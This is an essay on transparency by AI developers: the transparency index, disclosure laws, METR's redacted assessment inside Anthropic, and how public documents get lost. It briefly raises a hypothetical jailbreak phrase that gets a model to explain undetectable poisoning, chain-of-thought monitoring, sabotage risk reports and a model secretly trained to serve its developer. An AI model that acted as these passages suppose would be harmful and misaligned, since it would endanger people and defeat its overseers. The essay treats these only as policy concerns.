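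A related problem is that some points reward good conduct rather than disclosure. Mistral's flagship had open weights in 2024, and in 2025 the company stated plainly that its new flagship did not. Mistral lost the point, even though readers knew in both years whether the weights were open. There are good reasons to want open weights, but a company that says it has withheld them hasn't concealed that decision.

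### When the score becomes a target

The critics' broadest objection was Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They feared that companies would hire people to write something about every indicator without saying anything useful, and called this a "pay-to-win" game that large companies would win because they could afford the staff.

The index team wanted companies to treat the scores as a target. In Stanford HAI's launch announcement, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani hopes that the comparison will motivate companies to improve. The team had also listed gaming among the known dangers of transparency in its first paper, and the critics complained that it had gone ahead with the index anyway.

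The 2025 scores don't fit the prediction very well. Two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66, well ahead of Google on 41, Amazon on 39 and Meta on 31. If money could buy a high score, these large companies chose not to spend it. Wan and colleagues suggest that major developers want to avoid coming last but have little reason to come first. This is a different problem from the gaming that critics feared, because a company that doesn't care about its score has no reason to game it.

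IBM took the target most seriously. Almost all of its answers follow the format of the examples the team sent out, but many contain real information. For instance, IBM estimated that one of its models had cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. An investor can use that figure whatever IBM's motive was for publishing it. Transparency scores are most vulnerable to Goodhart's law when a company can earn a point without supplying the information the point is supposed to represent, and much less so when it has to publish that information to earn the point.

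A company can also improve its score without changing any of its practices. Companies choose which model counts as their flagship, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company could nominate its most transparent model instead of its most important one. They give guidance on the choice, but admitted in 2024 that they couldn't see enough of a company's operations to check it.

A target can also discourage companies from going further. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a proposal on models that developers use inside their own companies, raises the same concern that developers might treat its list as a maximum rather than a minimum. The index team can respond by raising the standard, as it did in 2025, but each increase makes the scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

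The critics also warned of transparency-washing, because a respectable university's score could make a company look accountable. Total scores make this especially easy. Anthropic ranked fourth with a score of 46 and got full marks for its policies on acceptable use and on how its models should behave, but it earned only 3 of the 34 points for how it built its model. The total would mislead someone worried about training data. Michener's complaint about the rating of freedom of information laws applies here, since good marks in one area can hide a failure in another. The team publishes the scores for each indicator, so a careful reader can find the gap, but a headline or an advertisement is likely to carry only the total.

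The team has largely met one of the critics' smaller requests, which was to report how much the scores changed after companies contested them. The 9.71-point figure gives that change for 2025. The critics also suggested showing disagreements between scorers as error bars. The team publishes the overall rate of agreement but still gives each company a single number.

### Other questions, other scores

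Transparency scores depend heavily on which questions the scorers ask. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, includes 21 questions based on the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act. The 39 models averaged 64%, and the top score went to Apertus, which Swiss AI designed with the Act in mind. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models scored 74%, while OpenAI scored 35 in the 2025 index for o3, a closed model. Both results could be accurate, because the models and the questions were different.

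*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scores models without asking developers for anything. Its software collects public documents, and several language models judge how complete they are. The argument for this is that the 2024 index relied on what developers chose to report about themselves, whereas transparency in practice depends on what people can find and check. Automatic scoring would at least stop rewarding companies for talking to the scorers, but it would also lose the new information those conversations produced, which was the index's clearest achievement in 2024.

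A narrower set of questions can be easier to interpret. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) has five indicators of whether developers report how well people can oversee a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each left something out, but at least one of them reported on each indicator. Anthropic defines and measures some of the concepts differently, so even when two companies both get a "yes" for disclosing a result, readers may not be able to compare the results.

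The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives credit only for public information. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues in 2024 that they were much more open with their customers than they could be in public. A developer that privately answers every question from its customers or a regulator can therefore get the same score as one that answers none.

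## Is it enough to inform regulators or selected researchers?

Laws on foundation models often require developers to give an authority information that they may keep from everyone else. A developer that obeys such a law has released the information, but most people who might want it still don't have it. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both work this way, though they differ in who receives which information.

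### Who gets what

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to provide different information to three audiences. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the technical documentation, which covers the model's design, how the developer trained and tested it, and how much computing power and energy it used. Companies that build the model into their own products get less documentation. It has to explain what the model can and can't do in enough detail for the companies to meet their own legal duties, but developers may leave out trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training data.

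The AI Office can find out a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but Article 53 does not give business customers or people living next to the data centre a right to that figure.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the first two sets of documents, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. It still has to publish the training data summary. Regulators usually get more information than the public, but for these exempt models they get nothing beyond the published summary.

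SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, starts with public disclosure. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they launch a new frontier model, a report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators took part.

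Two kinds of information go to California's Office of Emergency Services instead. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months. The other is a report of any critical safety incident, normally within 15 days. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't use it to obtain them. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the details combined and anonymised.

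SB 53 also lets companies redact the documents they publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

The two laws differ on this last rule. Someone who reads a redacted Californian report should at least learn that something is missing, but an EU training data summary doesn't show what information the AI Office holds on the same model or whether it has asked for any.

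*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them because companies have most of the technical expertise. Government bodies then have the power to verify what the companies claim. The public and government have different roles under this approach, and neither is meant to replace the other. In the report that first proposed the approach to California, Bommasani and colleagues list public information as one of three main instruments, along with third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection.

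SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It divides audiences in much the same way as SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident rather than 15 days.

Congress has not passed a disclosure law, but two bills are pending. Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act in September 2026 (Targeted News Service). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce it, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). An older House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the FTC list what information developers must give the agency and, separately, what they must give the public.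 Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* puts that bill's threshold at 10 million monthly users and lists its latest action as referral to a House committee on 26 March. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Reasons to restrict the audience

The clearest reason to inform only regulators or selected researchers is security. Suppose Fennick, the invented company with the model for pharmacists, discovers a phrase that reliably gets the model to explain how to poison a child without leaving a trace. A regulator needs the phrase to check that Fennick has fixed the problem, but publishing it before the fix would mostly help people who want to poison someone.

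Trade secrets are a more contested reason for withholding information from the public. A developer spends heavily to find out which training methods work, and rivals who could read the details could copy those methods for free. If rivals saw every disclosure, developers would also have a reason to record and test less. Privacy is a simpler reason, since a full report of a safety incident might include a patient's conversation with the model, which the regulator may need but the public doesn't.

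Expert readers can also interpret raw material that could mislead most people. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from METR's work inside Anthropic. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. Someone who had seen only the polls might have overestimated that speedup by a factor of six.

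Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) combines several of these reasons. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

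Security is a reason to keep information from attackers, trade secrecy a reason to keep it from rivals, and privacy a reason to keep it from strangers. The public loses access too, because a developer can't publish something to everyone except its rivals. These arguments can justify telling fewer people, but they give a developer little reason to withhold information from a regulator that can keep it secret.

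### Reasons to insist on the public

If only a regulator receives the information, its usefulness depends on that regulator, which may lack the staff to read it or be too close to the companies or to politicians. Singer and colleagues think California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, suggests that companies might be wary of letting the FTC write the rules when critics accuse it of politicisation. Companies worry about unfair treatment, but a politicised regulator could also ignore a favoured company's bad test results, and if those results were confidential, nobody else would know about them.

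Regulators can also be secretive about their own work. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported growing concern about the lack of transparency around the Trump administration's AI security framework. When the rules for a review are obscure, outsiders can't tell whether a model that passed it met a demanding standard or a trivial one. Voters have the same problem with the electoral tribunals Michener describes, which check political parties' accounts but publish only a summary.

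Whoever selects the audience also has to guess in advance who will notice which problems. In an earlier letter published by Senator Britt's office, the senators behind the AI Systems Transparency Act compared model and system cards to nutrition labels and argued that public disclosure helps outside evaluators as well as organisations, governments and consumers. A doctor in Nairobi whom nobody would have thought to include might recognise a dangerous pattern in Fennick's errors that both the regulator and a Californian laboratory would miss.

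Another weakness of relying on selected researchers is that they need the developer's permission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges, who helped to write the 2023 critique of the transparency index, also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and isn't properly independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

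Gyges is right about authority, because an evaluator that works by permission can report what it finds but can't insist on access. The argument about independence is less decisive, because evaluators on good terms with a company sometimes reach conclusions it won't like. Two months after Gyges wrote, METR published an assessment that openly described how much Anthropic had removed from it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR also acknowledged it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. This is the pressure Gyges has in mind, and readers can't measure how much it affected what METR wrote.

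Even a government institute can depend on a company's consent, as METR does. The UK AI Security Institute has its own experts and tests advanced models before and after their release, and it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. But Ruberry reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute, which led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but it was able to refuse because the institute had no legal right to the information.

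A single refusal isn't evidence that Anthropic avoids scrutiny in general. The following month, it was hosting six METR employees in its offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A company that admits one evaluator and refuses another may be more open overall than one that admits neither. But it has still chosen its own examiner, and members of the public who trust the UK institute more than METR can't reverse that choice.

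### METR inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic is about as favourable a test of selective access as one could design. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, and METR was frank about the limits. The question also matters to many people outside the company, because if models help to build better models, progress could become too fast for anyone to oversee.

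METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, computing, headcount and the use of AI, as well as forecasts for a future model. They didn't test the unreleased models and hadn't asked to. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

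Anthropic could decline individual requests. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing an embarrassing result. But the check would have interested a lot of people, and METR couldn't do it alone.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

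Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

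Anthropic's reason, that the details could help rival developers, is plausible because a rival could copy the methods if it knew which ones produced the gains. Keeping the details secret also protects Anthropic's lead. That doesn't make the reason false, but the public can't find out how much of the material would have helped a rival. Brinsa points out that METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it. He also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

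Readers can still learn quite a lot from the public evidence, which rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR got figures between 1.1 and 2.9 when it analysed the same scores in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The assessment also drew on scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old pace. The internal models make that much harder to believe.

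Bot Mutiny concludes that readers can't check METR's central conclusion themselves. That is true of the overall judgement, but the benchmarks alone give a range of 1.1 to 2.9, similar to the 1.3 to 3 that METR reached using all the evidence it saw. The comparison is rough because the two ranges measure different kinds of uncertainty. Still, it suggests that a sceptic who ignored all the hidden evidence would have to take the possibility of a large acceleration seriously.

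The redactions matter more for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Benchmark scores show that Anthropic has sped up, but they are little help in explaining why or predicting what might slow it down. Anthropic removed the evidence on bottlenecks, among other material. A legislator who wants to know whether there is time to write a law has to trust METR's assessment of those bottlenecks, which matter most to the answer. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

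METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that no member of the public could have found. In the public report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

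The public sentence may well have been accurate, but someone who read it would have thought Anthropic's estimate was well below two, when the company thought it might already have passed that point. Only a reader with both versions could notice the discrepancy. This is strong evidence that selected readers can help everyone else, and also that Anthropic's two audiences had different impressions for about three months.

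Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He also wants Congress to subpoena the full version, which is sensible. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is fear of helping rivals. That explains why it wouldn't publish the evidence, but it is a poor reason for legislators not to see it in confidence.

### Letting everyone see the research

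The opposite extreme is to open almost all AI research to everyone. *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, proposes this as part of an agreement between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that under the plan's central rule, everyone can see roughly everything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Anyone can also run any experiment that a researcher at a developer can run.

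Cotra works at METR and had just helped produce its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. She describes how METR was limited in what it could ask, even with selective access. Every question in its questionnaire to the companies had to be obviously connected to the risk that models might act against their developers' intentions. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form other than ordinary language, which all four companies said theirs did not, but it couldn't simply ask them to describe their training in detail.

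The evaluators could only look for problems they had already thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. For months afterwards, while the companies decided what to redact, only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss all the information. When the group could talk to more people, new considerations came up straight away.

Under total research transparency, scientists wouldn't have to explain in advance why a detail might matter. They could also check directly whether a developer was following a rule. Cotra thinks rival developers would make especially good inspectors, because they have the expertise and a motive to find faults. Outsiders would also be much more likely to notice if a developer had secretly trained a model to serve the developer's own interests, which would be important if governments and armies came to depend on the model.

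She acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects the world will probably settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, and METR's job is to build it.

The proposal depends heavily on the international agreement around it. If developers are racing, publishing every training method helps all of them go faster, which is the danger Anthropic gives as its reason for redacting METR's report. In *Plan A*, governments have already agreed to control the pace, so a method that leaks to a rival does less harm. Someone could therefore consistently support the full version under such an agreement but oppose it now, without one.

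Total research transparency would still protect customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information, and nobody, including the developer's own researchers, would be allowed to see or copy the model's weights directly. The rule gives the public the same access as those researchers. Many people couldn't use everything it released. The owner of the gardening forum could search the training data, but few pharmacists could learn from training code whether a model gives safe doses. Most would still need someone to test the model and explain the results.

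### Transparent to whom?

When someone claims that a developer is transparent, one can always ask to whom, and usually about what. Anthropic was very transparent with METR about its research, much less so with the public, and not at all with the UK institute about what tests of the latest model would have revealed. Using one word for all three relationships would hide the facts that people disagree about.

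When people call a company transparent without saying to whom, they usually mean to the public. If Fennick advertised itself as "a transparent company" because it had sent its test results to a regulator in confidence, its customers would have good reason to complain. It could accurately call itself "transparent to the regulator." The confidential report would still be worthwhile, since a regulator that can act on the results may protect patients better than a public file that nobody reads.

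Openly saying what is missing, and why, is a limited form of transparency, because it reveals the developer's decision to withhold something but not the thing itself. How much this helps depends on how specific the developer is. A pharmacist would learn very little from "We have removed some confidential results." If she instead read "We have removed the wording of 12 questions that produced lethal doses for children, because people could misuse it," she could avoid using the model for children, or ask the regulator whether Fennick had fixed the problem.

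A developer may be wrong about its reasons for withholding information, or may not be telling the whole truth. An outsider who has seen both the full and redacted versions can help check those reasons. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its report with and without redactions, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. This gave readers who trusted METR some reason to accept the redactions.

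A later case was weaker. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* didn't consider whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out. METR (2026) did review the argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A report without redactions can therefore conceal more than a heavily redacted one, because readers may not realise that they are seeing a summary of the evidence rather than the evidence itself.

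Notices have limits even when the developer is completely honest. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. A developer could also publish an accurate reason for every omission without answering a particular reader's question. If OpenAI explained that it had left out the domain names to protect a trade secret, the forum's owner would understand that decision better but still not know whether the company had used her members' posts.

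## Can information be public and still hard to find?

Suppose Fennick, the invented developer, puts its warning about weights in pounds under the heading "Supplementary unit analysis" in the ninth appendix of a technical paper. Anyone can read the paper, and the warning is clear. But a pharmacist who reads the model's main page and searches the site for "children" will probably never see it, so the warning is public but hard to find.

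Michener and Bersch count findability as part of visibility, but findability is worth separating from availability because the two problems have different fixes. Fennick could fix its findability problem by adding one link, whereas a developer that has withheld a fact has to release it.

### How public facts get lost

Facts about a single model are often spread over several documents. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured how much this matters for 26 models that can write software, all from Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for download. A language model scored what the developers had disclosed about 20 subjects, including licensing, energy use and wages. A subject got 0 if the documents didn't mention it and 5 if they gave specific details with something an outsider could check.

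The average score was 1.77 when Xu and colleagues used only the model cards, and 2.82 when they also read the documents that the cards and their data fields pointed to. The share of subjects with a score of 0 fell from 55% to 34%, so more than a third of the apparent gaps came from reading only the cards.

The scoring method slightly exaggerates the gain from reading more documents, because each model keeps its best score from any document, so an extra document can raise a score but never lower it. Some individual cases are still hard to dismiss. The card for one version of OLMo 2, an open model, has nothing on emissions, but the technical paper reports that the initial training used 131 megawatt-hours of energy and emitted about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An automated tool that lists a model's components identified this paper but still recorded the energy use as missing.

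Other gaps remained even after Xu and colleagues had followed the links. The average score for information on the working conditions of the people behind the models was still only 0.54, and better links wouldn't supply what was missing.

Scattered documents can also make a developer look more secretive than it is. When Xu and colleagues compared successive releases using only model cards, they counted 14 large falls in disclosure and 7 large rises. When they included the linked documents, they counted 7 falls and 16 rises, because developers had often put the information there instead. This problem is less likely to affect the transparency index's examples of companies that stopped disclosing, because the index team searches well beyond model cards and then shows each company what it found.

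Inconsistent headings can make information hard to find even within one document. *AI Transparency Atlas* reports 947 different section names across 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and even licences appeared under 8. A reader who knows where one developer puts its safety tests may have to search for them again in another developer's model card.

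Companies also publish the same kind of information in different places. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post documentation about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites OpenAI's, which was in its help centre, and Anthropic's, which was on its trust portal, a separate site. Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including Ads, Search, YouTube and Gemini, so someone looking for information about Gemini might not recognise it as the right document.

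Language is another barrier. Some documents about Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models weren't available in English, so Wan and colleagues relied on a Chinese-speaking member of their team to read them. Translation software can help readers who have found such a document, but a search in English may not bring it up.

Pages also move, change or disappear. The index team linked to archived copies of its evidence in 2023 for this reason, and Xu and colleagues recorded when they downloaded each document and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Most readers don't take such precautions. If a hospital buys access to a model because of a test result on the developer's website, and the developer later rewrites the page, the hospital may be unable to show what it relied on.

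Finally, a reader may find a document about a different model. The data fields for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 pointed to a paper about DeepSeekMoE, an underlying technique, rather than one about the model itself. Developers also use the same papers for whole families of models. A reader can quickly find an energy figure, copy it accurately and still attribute it to the wrong model.

### Who was at fault over BLOOM-Z?

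Someone who searches for a fact and doesn't find it can't tell whether it was never published or they missed it. This led to a dispute over the 2023 edition of the transparency index, when the team still gathered all its evidence by searching.

Bommasani and colleagues describe their search method in an appendix. They gave every indicator a list of keywords. They typed the model's name and a keyword into Google, limited the search to the developer's website and read the first ten results. To learn about GPT-4's energy efficiency, for example, they searched OpenAI's site for "gpt-4 energy" and "gpt-4 efficien", presumably to catch both "efficient" and "efficiency". They also searched for the keywords in a list of central documents for each model.

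The researchers searched in private browser windows so that Google wouldn't tailor the results to them. They stopped looking once they had one piece of evidence that fully settled an indicator. If they found nothing about how a developer distributed its model, they sometimes tried the service themselves.

Lambert and his co-authors complained in their EleutherAI critique that this method had missed facts about BigScience's BLOOM-Z. The index marked BLOOM-Z as not reporting who owned the computers used to build it, but the critics said this was in the model's paper, which BigScience had clearly linked at the start of the documentation. The index also took off points for missing details of the data, although the model card linked to extensive data documentation.

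The critics suspected that the team had excluded research papers altogether. That seems wrong, because the BLOOM-Z paper is first on the team's list of central documents for the model. But the team could still have missed the fact, because a paper can name the supercomputer its authors used without containing any of the keywords for "hardware owner".

The team may instead have read the passage and decided that it didn't meet the indicator's criteria, in which case the dispute would be about scoring rather than searching. The team sent all ten companies their scores before publication, including Hugging Face, which it scored for BLOOM-Z. All ten replied and eight contested some scores, so Hugging Face had at least one chance to point out the passage.

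If the critics have described the documents accurately, the searchers were mostly at fault. A machine learning researcher would look in the model's paper first, and a prominent link is about all the help they need. BigScience couldn't have been expected to write its paper to match someone else's keywords.

The documentation still wasn't ideal for everyone. The six sources on the team's list cover both BLOOM-Z and BLOOM, the earlier model it was adapted from. A journalist who wanted to know who owned the computers might not have thought to open a technical paper, or might have been unsure which model a passage described. BigScience could have helped by naming the owner in one line on the model card.

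### People and an AI agent search for the same facts

In 2025 Wan and colleagues compared two searches for information on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. The team searched by hand, while an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 worked through the same 100 indicators. The agent could run up to ten web searches per indicator and open PDF files. Both searches were limited to official sources.

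Team members then compared the results. The table gives the average number of indicators per company on which one searcher found more than the other.

| Subject | The agent missed information that people found | The agent found extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model itself | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use of the model | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All 100 indicators | 8 | 13 |

The agent came out ahead for five of the six companies. For Alibaba, each searcher found more than the other on 16 indicators.

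Wan and colleagues think the pattern reflects where the facts are found. Learning how a company built its model usually requires reading a few long documents closely, which people did better than the agent. Facts about how the model is used tend to be simple but scattered over many pages, which suited the agent because it could run many searches.

These figures are also evidence of how hard the information is to find. The team knew the indicators very well and spent weeks searching, yet it overlooked relevant information on 13 indicators for the average company. An ordinary customer would presumably miss much more. Some of the overlooked information may have added little to what the team already had, and the comparison leaves out any facts that both searchers missed.

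The team's mistakes were mostly failures to find information, but the agent also returned material that only looked relevant. Wan and colleagues often needed detailed knowledge of an indicator to recognize this. A pharmacist who asked such an agent about children's doses might get a test on adults, which would leave her worse off than getting no result.

### Does AI search let developers off?

One could argue that developers no longer need to worry much about whether a fact is on a website's main page or in an appendix if a reader's software can search every page for a few pence.

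Searching for this information has become cheaper. The software behind *AI Transparency Atlas* covered 50 models for less than $3 in total. But cheap searches can still be incomplete. The software gave xAI about 80%, one of the highest scores, although xAI tied for last in the 2025 index. Different questions may explain the gap, but a high automated score doesn't prove that a company hides little.

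Xu and colleagues later tested close reading, which was the agent's main weakness in 2025. They had people score 230 pairs of documents and subjects without seeing the language model's scores. After weighting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that the model would give exactly the same score as a person 76% of the time. On 80 pairs that two people scored separately, the people agreed with each other 79% of the time, and the model agreed with them 69% of the time. So a medium-sized open model was already close to human performance at reading a passage it was given.

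Deciding which passages to give it was harder. Xu and colleagues checked by hand where the links in each card's text led and whether each technical paper described the right model or release. For long papers, they used keywords to select paragraphs, which they acknowledge could miss passages worded differently. The same weakness may have affected the search for BLOOM-Z. Current agents are probably better than either system at following links and reading whole papers, but none of these studies tested them.

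Even an excellent agent can't give a reader much confidence that information doesn't exist. If it finds no test on children's doses, there may have been no test, or the result may be in a document that nobody linked to. The agent also has to guess when a developer's page doesn't make clear which version of a model it covers, though better software may guess more accurately.

AI changes what counts as reasonable effort. A developer that spreads its facts over ten well-labelled, connected pages deserves less blame now than in 2023, because most readers have a tool that can go through them. Pages with no links to them, misleading titles or missing version numbers are still as much the developer's fault as before. AI also makes tidying up easier, since a developer can have an agent index its own documents and its staff can correct the mistakes, which outsiders often can't do.

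### A share price and a restaurant window

The stock market is a useful comparison because investors have strong reasons to look for information. On Sunday 3 May 1998, the front page of the New York Times reported on two drugs that had made tumours in mice disappear. Shares in EntreMed, the small company developing them, had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they reached $85 and closed at $51.81. An index of biotechnology shares also rose 7.5% that day, according to NYU Stern.

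The findings weren't new, since Nature had published results on one of the drugs more than five months earlier and the New York Times itself had reported them then. In the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, the company's chief financial officer attributed the jump to wider awareness of the research rather than any new finding. The shares had risen 28% to $15.25 when the Nature paper came out, but by May they were back to roughly their earlier price.

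The front-page article differed from the earlier one in more than its position, so the reaction to it doesn't show that the information had been almost invisible until then. Medical Economics points out that the front-page article was much bolder, with optimistic quotations and the word "cure", and suggests that the earlier one had little effect because it claimed less. The price then settled at around $30 over the next three weeks, so some of Monday's buyers had probably overreacted.

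An investor who looked up EntreMed in April could easily have found the Nature paper, even though few people had noticed it. Critics shouldn't treat public indifference as proof that a developer hid something, but a developer also shouldn't be able to defend a hard-to-find test result by pointing out that readers ignore prominent ones too.

Restaurant hygiene grades seem to offer better evidence that putting information in front of people helps. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a card in their windows with the letter grade from their latest inspection, so diners no longer had to look for the result. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and the cards reduced hospital admissions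 for food-borne illness by 20%.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the last result with more hospital data and new data on reported illnesses, and found that it didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the cards appeared, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards anyway. When the researchers ran the same analysis on other southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

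Their criticism is about illness and doesn't show that diners ignored the cards. But the cards are an imperfect test of discoverability, because the county had also reduced a detailed inspection to a single letter. Any effect on customers could have come from the simple grade as well as its place in the window. The safest lesson for AI developers is that a prominent notice can reach people who would never search for it, but may not make anyone safer.

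### Practical obscurity

A public record can be hard to find, and American law sometimes protects that obscurity. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record. Many entries in such records were already public, but they were held in courthouses and police stations around the country, and anyone who wanted them would have to search place by place. The Supreme Court let the FBI withhold its compiled version, holding that people have a privacy interest in keeping this "practical obscurity".

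The Court was deciding what the government could withhold, so the case doesn't give anyone a right to well-organised information. It does undermine the argument that a developer has done all it can for readers once each fact is public somewhere, because the Court would have had nothing to protect if a scattered record and a compiled one were equivalent.

The reason for protecting obscurity also doesn't apply to most of what developers publish. A private person may have good reason to want an old arrest to stay hard to find, but a company has no comparable privacy claim over a safety test that it has published or that the law requires it to publish.

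Training data is different because it contains other people's words. If OpenAI let anyone search the full text, the owner of the gardening forum could check for her members' posts, but a stalker could look up everything one of those members wrote ten years ago. A tool that only reported whether a website was in the data would answer the owner's question without exposing her members.

### Six principles for transparency reports

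*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers regularly publish reports in a common format. Its six principles are based on the strengths and weaknesses of the reports social media companies began to publish after Google's first one in 2010.

- Centralisation: the developer gathers the information in one predictable place.
- Structure: the report has clear sections that address specific questions.
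- Context: the developer explains what readers need in order to interpret the information, such as what it counts as a "user".
- Independent specification: someone other than the developer decides what the report has to cover.
- Standardisation: all developers use the same layout and report on the same indicators.
- Methods: the developer states how it calculated its figures.

The best social media reports already followed the principles on centralisation, structure and context. They generally failed on the other three, so companies could leave out unflattering subjects and outsiders struggled to compare the reports.

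Information about a model is easiest to find when developers gather it in one report with a standard structure. Someone who has found the energy figure in one such report knows where to look in the next. But a report on the developer's own website may not be enough, since many people get models elsewhere. Meta's Llama 2, for example, was also available through Microsoft Azure and Hugging Face. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want developers to distribute their reports through those channels too.

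They also suggest that governments could collect the reports in a single database, as the EU planned to do for online platforms. The first reports under the EU's platform rules showed how useful standard questions can be. X disclosed that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose main language was English, but no more than two for Dutch, Polish and several other languages.

Copies in several places can become inconsistent, so each should name the exact model and version it describes and link to the current original. Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of labelling. Without it, centralising the reports could spread outdated figures more widely.

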